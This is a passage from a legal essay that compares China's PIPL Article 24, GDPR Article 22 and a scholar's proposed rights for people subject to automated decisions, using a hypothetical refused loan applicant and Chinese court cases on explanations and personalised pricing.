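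The early history of the right also supported a sceptical view. France had its law in 1978 and the EU its directive in 1995, but Huq found that neither had much practical effect. According to *The right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, some member states treated the directive as a ban, while others allowed automated decisions unless the person objected. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that Article 22 has failed at everything from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to support human agency in other ways, not only by putting a human in the loop.

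The best reply is that the right has become more useful since 2020. The SCHUFA ruling extended it to credit bureaus, and the Amsterdam court did not take Uber's claim of human review at face value. Guo Rongjin (郭戎晉) discusses another case in *自動化決策國際規範比較研究與我國法制發展建議*, involving the Italian delivery company Foodinho. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the company 2.6 million euros, partly because its riders had no proper way to get human intervention or contest the decisions of its algorithms. These cases show that the rules can bind companies, but a regulator imposed the fine and a union supported Uber's drivers, and Chen would probably have neither kind of help.

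A Chinese paper on automated government decisions, *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* (2025), also defends a right to refuse, arguing that people need it because they have so much less power than the authorities. It prefers a compromise between a pure ban and a pure individual right because it finds each too limited. The argument from unequal power applies fairly well to a large lender, but less well to a company whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

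### A better machine instead of a human

Huq finds that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and wider harm to society. People can be less accurate than machines. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the American city of Flint stopped using a program that located defective water pipes, and the people who took over the task found them at a far lower rate.

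Huq would not let machines make moral judgments or decide cases where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as a job with no good measure of performance. In other cases, people would have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. Huq's argument covers decisions by the state, which can lead to prison or the loss of a basic income, so the case for a human decision should be strongest there. If it fails there, a general right to a human decision from private lenders looks harder to defend.

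In statistics, a model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates. If it gives 1,000 borrowers a 12% risk of default, about 120 of them should default. Calibration is valuable, but a calibrated model can still be wrong about Chen, who may be in the 12% group only because of a false entry. Huq's broader standard could require the lender to correct the entry, but someone still has to discover that it is false. Huq quotes a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for housing assistance. The error was discovered only when a conscientious employee looked into it.

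The best reply to Huq is therefore to defend a narrower right than the one Huq attacks. The model can make the first decision on every application, and a person can review only those where the applicant objects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong refusals but also 10% of the correct ones. Reviewing all 1,000 would correct 30 mistakes and create 95. If 60 people object and half of them were wrongly refused, review would correct 18 mistakes and create three. The gain depends on wrongly refused applicants being more likely than others to object, which is another reason to give applicants an explanation first.

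Calibration is also hard to check in lending. Chen's lender refuses everyone who scores below 600, so it never finds out how many of them would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random selection of them, at some cost, but Chen could not. She can prove with a receipt that she repaid a loan, but a right to a well-calibrated decision would need a regulator or an outside auditor to test the model.

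## The proposal and China's Personal Information Protection Law

The PIPL, in force since 1 November 2021, gives people in China two of the three claims that Lin proposed. Under Article 24, they can ask for an explanation of an important automated decision and refuse decisions that a company makes solely by computer. Article 24 does not mention the third, human intervention.

### What Article 24 provides

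Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse and assess people's habits, hobbies, or financial, health and credit status, and making decisions on that basis, according to the translation in China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021). Chen's loan refusal easily fits this definition. A credit bureau that only sells scores is a harder case, because it could argue, as SCHUFA unsuccessfully did in the EU, that its customers make the decisions. Wu Yuyang (2024), in *歐洲法院針對「一般資料保護規則」中「自動化決策」適用範圍之解釋*, notes that the SCHUFA ruling could bring any provider of important automated decision support under Article 22 of the GDPR. Chinese courts do not have to follow that ruling.

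Paragraph 1 of Article 24 applies to every automated decision that uses personal information. A company must make the decision transparent and the result fair and impartial, and it may not differentiate unreasonably between people in price or other terms of trade. Scholars disagree about the word "unreasonably". Wen and Zhu attribute to Wang Yuan the view that a difference breaks the law only if it is larger than a reasonable person would accept, or if it offends someone's dignity. They object that most personalised prices differ by only a few yuan, so the paragraph would almost never apply under this test. They would ask instead why the prices differ. A discount for new customers would be lawful, but a surcharge of any size would be unlawful if an algorithm derived it from someone's shopping history.

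Paragraph 2 covers marketing and information pushed to people, such as product recommendations. The company must offer either an option that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

Chen would rely on paragraph 3. If a company's automated decision has a major impact on a person's rights and interests, that person may require an explanation and may refuse to let the company decide solely by automated means. The word "solely" limits only the right to refuse. On this wording, a lender that has a clerk click through its loan rejections may avoid that right, but it still owes Chen an explanation.

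The third paragraph does not define "major impact". A refused loan should qualify. Wen and Zhu would also include everything in the first two paragraphs, such as personalised prices and marketing, because all three paragraphs belong to one article and should be read together. This would help customers, but it is a strained reading because "major impact" would then exclude very little.

A company could argue that Article 24 does not apply to data it has anonymised, because such data no longer counts as personal information. But a seller who knows only a customer's sex, age and income can still charge them more. Wen and Zhu therefore argue that the article should apply whenever the data identifies someone as a particular kind of consumer.

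Article 50 turns these claims into private rights. A company must provide a convenient way to exercise them. If it turns a request down, it must give reasons, and the person can then sue, so Chen should write to the lender before she goes to court. The article sets no deadline for the lender's reply, whereas the GDPR normally allows a month.

The PIPL also imposes duties on the lender that apply whether or not Chen does anything. Article 54 requires regular compliance audits. Article 55 requires the lender to assess how automated decisions will affect people before it starts making those decisions, and to keep a record. As China Justice Observer points out, the law does not specify whether the lender must publish any of this.

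### The drafts

China's legislature published the first draft of the PIPL in October 2020. The clause on automated decisions, then Article 25, already contained the right to an explanation and the right to refuse. It applied when a person *believed* that automated decision-making had a major impact on their interests. The company had to ensure that the decision was transparent and the result "fair and reasonable", and anyone who used automated decisions for marketing had to offer an option that ignored personal characteristics.

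The second draft, of April 2021, removed the reference to the person's belief and required the decision itself to have a major impact. This narrowed the rights, because a lender can dispute the size of an impact more easily than it can dispute what Chen believes. The second draft also let companies that market to people offer a way to refuse instead of an untargeted option.

The final text of August 2021 did not change the two rights. It replaced "fair and reasonable" with "fair and impartial", required a convenient way to refuse marketing, and added the ban on unreasonable differences in price and other terms. The ban was a response to public anger about companies that charged loyal customers more. Wen and Zhu cite an explanation in which the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission says Article 24 is aimed directly at this practice. The last round of drafting also added the sentence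 in Article 50 that lets people sue.

None of the three versions included a right to human intervention.

### Comparison with Lin's proposal and the GDPR

| | Lin's proposal | GDPR Article 22 | PIPL Article 24(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company's automated decision | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An automated decision with a major impact on the person's rights and interests |
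| Explanation | A right | Not in Article 22, but Article 15(1)(h) provides one | A right |
| Objection or refusal | A right to contest or reject the decision | A general ban, and a right to contest decisions that rest on contract or consent | A right to refuse decisions made solely by automated means |
| Human intervention | A right | A right, where the decision rests on contract or consent | Not mentioned |
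| Exceptions | Not known | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | None listed |

The second and third columns differ most in their last row. Article 24 lists no exceptions, so on its face a Chinese lender, unlike one in the EU, cannot use Chen's consent to override her refusal. The lender may, however, decide automatically until she refuses.

English translations can make Article 24 look closer to Lin's proposal than it is. Wang Menglu writes that the individual "may object to" a solely automated decision, but the Chinese verb, 拒绝, means to refuse. Lin's right would also cover arguing that a particular result is wrong, which the verb does not clearly include.

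### What follows a refusal

Suppose Chen writes to the lender to refuse its automated decision. Article 24 does not specify what the lender must do next. It could pass her application to a loan officer, or it could reply that it lends only through its model and close the file, in which case her refusal would achieve nothing. Wen and Zhu report that the conditions and legal consequences of refusal are both disputed, and *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* describes the right as relatively crudely constructed.

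The first answer fits the text better. Chen may refuse a decision made *solely* by automated means, which implies that another kind of decision is available. Wang Yuan's view that refusal leads indirectly to human involvement rests on similar reasoning. If the lender could close the file, only people who no longer wanted the loan could use the right without losing anything. Even so, a court would have to read the duty to reconsider into the law and decide who reviews the case, how soon and with what evidence.

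The wording also leaves unclear whether Chen can only opt out before the model runs or can also reject a result she has already received. Lin's later article 自动决策算法的风险识别与区分规制 (roughly, "Identifying the risks of automated decision algorithms and regulating them differently") appeared in the journal 比较法研究 in 2022. Wen and Zhu cite it for the argument that agreeing to let a platform process one's data and accepting the result are separate stages, so someone who did not refuse the processing can still refuse the result, including a personalised price. If Lin holds this view, it makes Article 24 considerably more useful to Chen, who learned about the model only when she received its result.

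Banking rules fill a small part of the gap. Measures that China's banking regulator issued in July 2020 require commercial banks that lend online to supplement automatic approval with manual review. But the bank sets the conditions that trigger the review. Chen cannot demand it, and her lender may not be a bank.

### Did Lin influence the law?

Lin's article could have influenced the law, but the dates are weak evidence that it did. If the article appeared in the fourth issue of 2020, it came out only a few months before the law's first draft. The legislature had put the law on its agenda in 2018, and drafting was probably well advanced by the summer of 2020. Lin could have shared the argument with drafters earlier, but there is no known record of this.

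Official statements point to international sources rather than to Lin. When Liu Junchen of the Legislative Affairs Commission presented the draft in October 2020, the speech referred to personal data rules from the OECD, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the EU, and to laws in more than 140 countries and regions. It credited no individual scholar, but such speeches rarely do, so Lin's absence is little evidence either way. The reference to the EU is more informative because the GDPR resembles paragraph 3. Article 22 of the GDPR also depends on whether a decision is "solely" automated and whether its effect is significant, and recital 71 lists an explanation among the safeguards. A drafter could have written paragraph 3 from the GDPR without reading Lin.

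The first edition of the Personal Information Security Specification, in effect from May 2018, was also available as a domestic source. It already contained a version of the clause on complaints about automated decisions.

Citations show that other scholars read Lin's work, but not that legislators did. Li cites Lin's 2019 article on data activity advisers, and Wen and Zhu cite Lin's 2022 article. Neither citation concerns the 2020 proposal.

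The closest later match is *商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现*, published in 2024, whose title is very similar to Lin's. It treats people's claims against commercial algorithms as a "bundle of rights", an open-ended set that courts and legislators can add to. The article builds on three rights: to know about the algorithm, to receive an explanation and to refuse the decision. It argues that some of these rights are written into statutes and others can be inferred from more basic rights. The article may well draw on Lin's work, but by 2024 its author could have taken the rights to explanation and refusal directly from Article 24.

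The best evidence that Lin's proposal did not strongly influence the PIPL is the absence of its third right, human intervention. This right distinguishes the proposal from a simple right to refuse, and the legislature left it out of every version of the law although both Lin and the GDPR offered a model. Some scholars also doubt that the PIPL follows the private-law approach at all. Wang Qinghua argues that the PIPL, unlike the Civil Code, treats rights over personal information as a new kind of public-law right, which the state has a duty to protect. Article 50 weakens this argument somewhat, since it lets people sue companies directly.

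No direct link between Lin's article and Article 24 is known. The likeliest explanation for the resemblance is that both drew on the GDPR.

### The rights in court

Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, write in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that paragraph 3 is vague and that courts have reviewed companies' explanations inconsistently. They propose that judges follow four steps. In Chen's case, the court would first ask whether the refusal had a major impact on her. It would then check whether the content of the lender's explanation was lawful, reasonable and within proper limits, for instance on trade secrets. Next it would decide how detailed an explanation of a loan refusal has to be, which might differ from what a video platform owes its users. Finally, it would apply the ordinary rules of civil liability. The scheme is sensible, but the third step leaves most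 of the difficulty to the individual judge.

In a case that the Beijing Internet Court publicised in September 2025, a platform's detection tool classified a user's short post as AI-generated text without the required label. The platform hid the post and penalised the user, whose appeal to the platform failed. The court found that the platform had not reasonably explained or supported the tool's result, and ordered it to withdraw the penalty. The user won under the service contract, so the case is only indirect evidence of how courts would apply Article 24. But it suggests that a customer can sometimes win by showing that the company cannot justify its decision, without proving how the algorithm works.

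Customers very rarely win cases about personalised prices. In one exception that Wen and Zhu cite, a customer had paid the travel platform Ctrip 2,889 yuan for a room that the hotel listed at about 1,378 yuan. The appeal court in Shaoxing treated a price so far above the market as fraud. The court relied on consumer law, not Article 24, and its reasoning does not help someone who pays four yuan too much for a delivery.

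The usual obstacle is proof, because a customer can compare prices with a friend but cannot show that personal data caused the difference. Platforms answer that prices change with the market, and courts have accepted this on little evidence. Wen and Zhu object that in Liu Quan's case against Meituan's operator, the company showed only that delivery fees changed over time. They argue that it should also have had to explain why the fees changed and by what standard.

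Article 69 of the PIPL presumes that the company was at fault, but the customer must still prove a violation and a loss. Wen and Zhu would extend the presumption. If the customer proves that the prices differed and that the platform had collected personal data beforehand, the platform would have to justify the difference, for example by showing that demand had changed or that it was running a normal promotion. This seems fair, because the platform has the pricing records. But the change could also produce many claims over trivial sums, and honest platforms would have to answer them too.

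Even a customer who proves the violation may not be able to prove how much she lost. Suppose she pays 32 yuan for a meal and her friend pays 28. Her provable loss is four yuan. But if the algorithm also overcharged the friend, and the price without personal data would have been 25, her real loss is seven. Wen and Zhu suggest fixed statutory damages, or using the right to an explanation to make the platform account for the difference. Chinese courts can already award up to 500,000 yuan when an online violation of personal rights causes a loss that is hard to calculate, as Wang Menglu notes, but few people will hire a lawyer over such a small loss.

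Cheng Xiao, in a 2021 commentary on the PIPL that Wen and Zhu cite, concludes that it makes little sense for individuals to examine automated decisions, because giving each of them the relevant data would be very expensive for platforms. In Cheng's view, transparency and fairness therefore have to depend on regulators. This argument is largely convincing for prices but less so for loans, where the sum is large enough to be worth disputing and the applicant may hold the document that would settle the matter.

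### Rules made since 2021

Later Chinese rules have relied more on regulators, while adding some claims for users. The most important are the provisions on recommendation algorithms, which four government departments issued jointly and which took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover personalised recommendations, rankings, search results and the dispatch of work to people such as couriers. Providers must tell users that an algorithm is operating and describe its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. Users can switch recommendations off, and can choose or delete the labels the system has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major impact on users' interests, the provider must explain it and take responsibility.

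According to a legal commentary translated by CSIS, an American research institute, these claims continue the GDPR's and PIPL's approach of giving people rights over data. Deleting a label may not be technically straightforward, the commentary adds, because the system infers the label rather than getting it from the person. The published draft of the provisions would have banned discriminatory or biased labels. The final text bans only labels based on illegal or harmful information, which the commentary describes as more workable. The change was a loss for someone in Chen's position, who might have been able to challenge a label such as "thin online record" as biased. Her claim would have been doubtful even under the draft, because the provisions concern services that recommend, rank or dispatch, and a credit model does not obviously do any of these.

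The penalties also differ widely. Wang Menglu reports that the 2022 provisions allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but only if the provider refuses to correct its conduct or the violation is serious. The PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. A large platform could easily ignore a fine under the 2022 provisions, but not one of this size.

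State Council regulations in force since July 2024 forbid businesses to charge consumers different prices for the same thing on the same terms without their knowledge. Customers no longer need to argue over what is "unreasonable", but they still have to show that the terms were the same. In November 2024 the internet regulator and other departments began a campaign against abusive algorithms, whose targets included price discrimination.

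Since 1 May 2025, separate measures have specified how the PIPL's audit duty applies. Companies that hold data on more than ten million people must have their compliance audited at least every two years, and the accompanying guidelines list automated decisions among the matters to check. An auditor could discover that Chen's lender has no procedure for people who refuse the model's decision, which Chen could not find out alone.

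The national standard on automated decisions is the closest thing to a manual for Article 24. The committee responsible for it issued a draft on 16 August 2023. Mok (2023), in *China Law & Practice*, summarises the draft as guidance on informing people about the automated processing of their data. The final version, GB/T 45392, took effect on 1 October 2025. Like the earlier Specification, it is a recommendation, so Chen cannot sue a lender merely for departing from it. Her lawyer could still cite it as evidence of what a competent lender does, which may help a judge decide whether an explanation was good enough.
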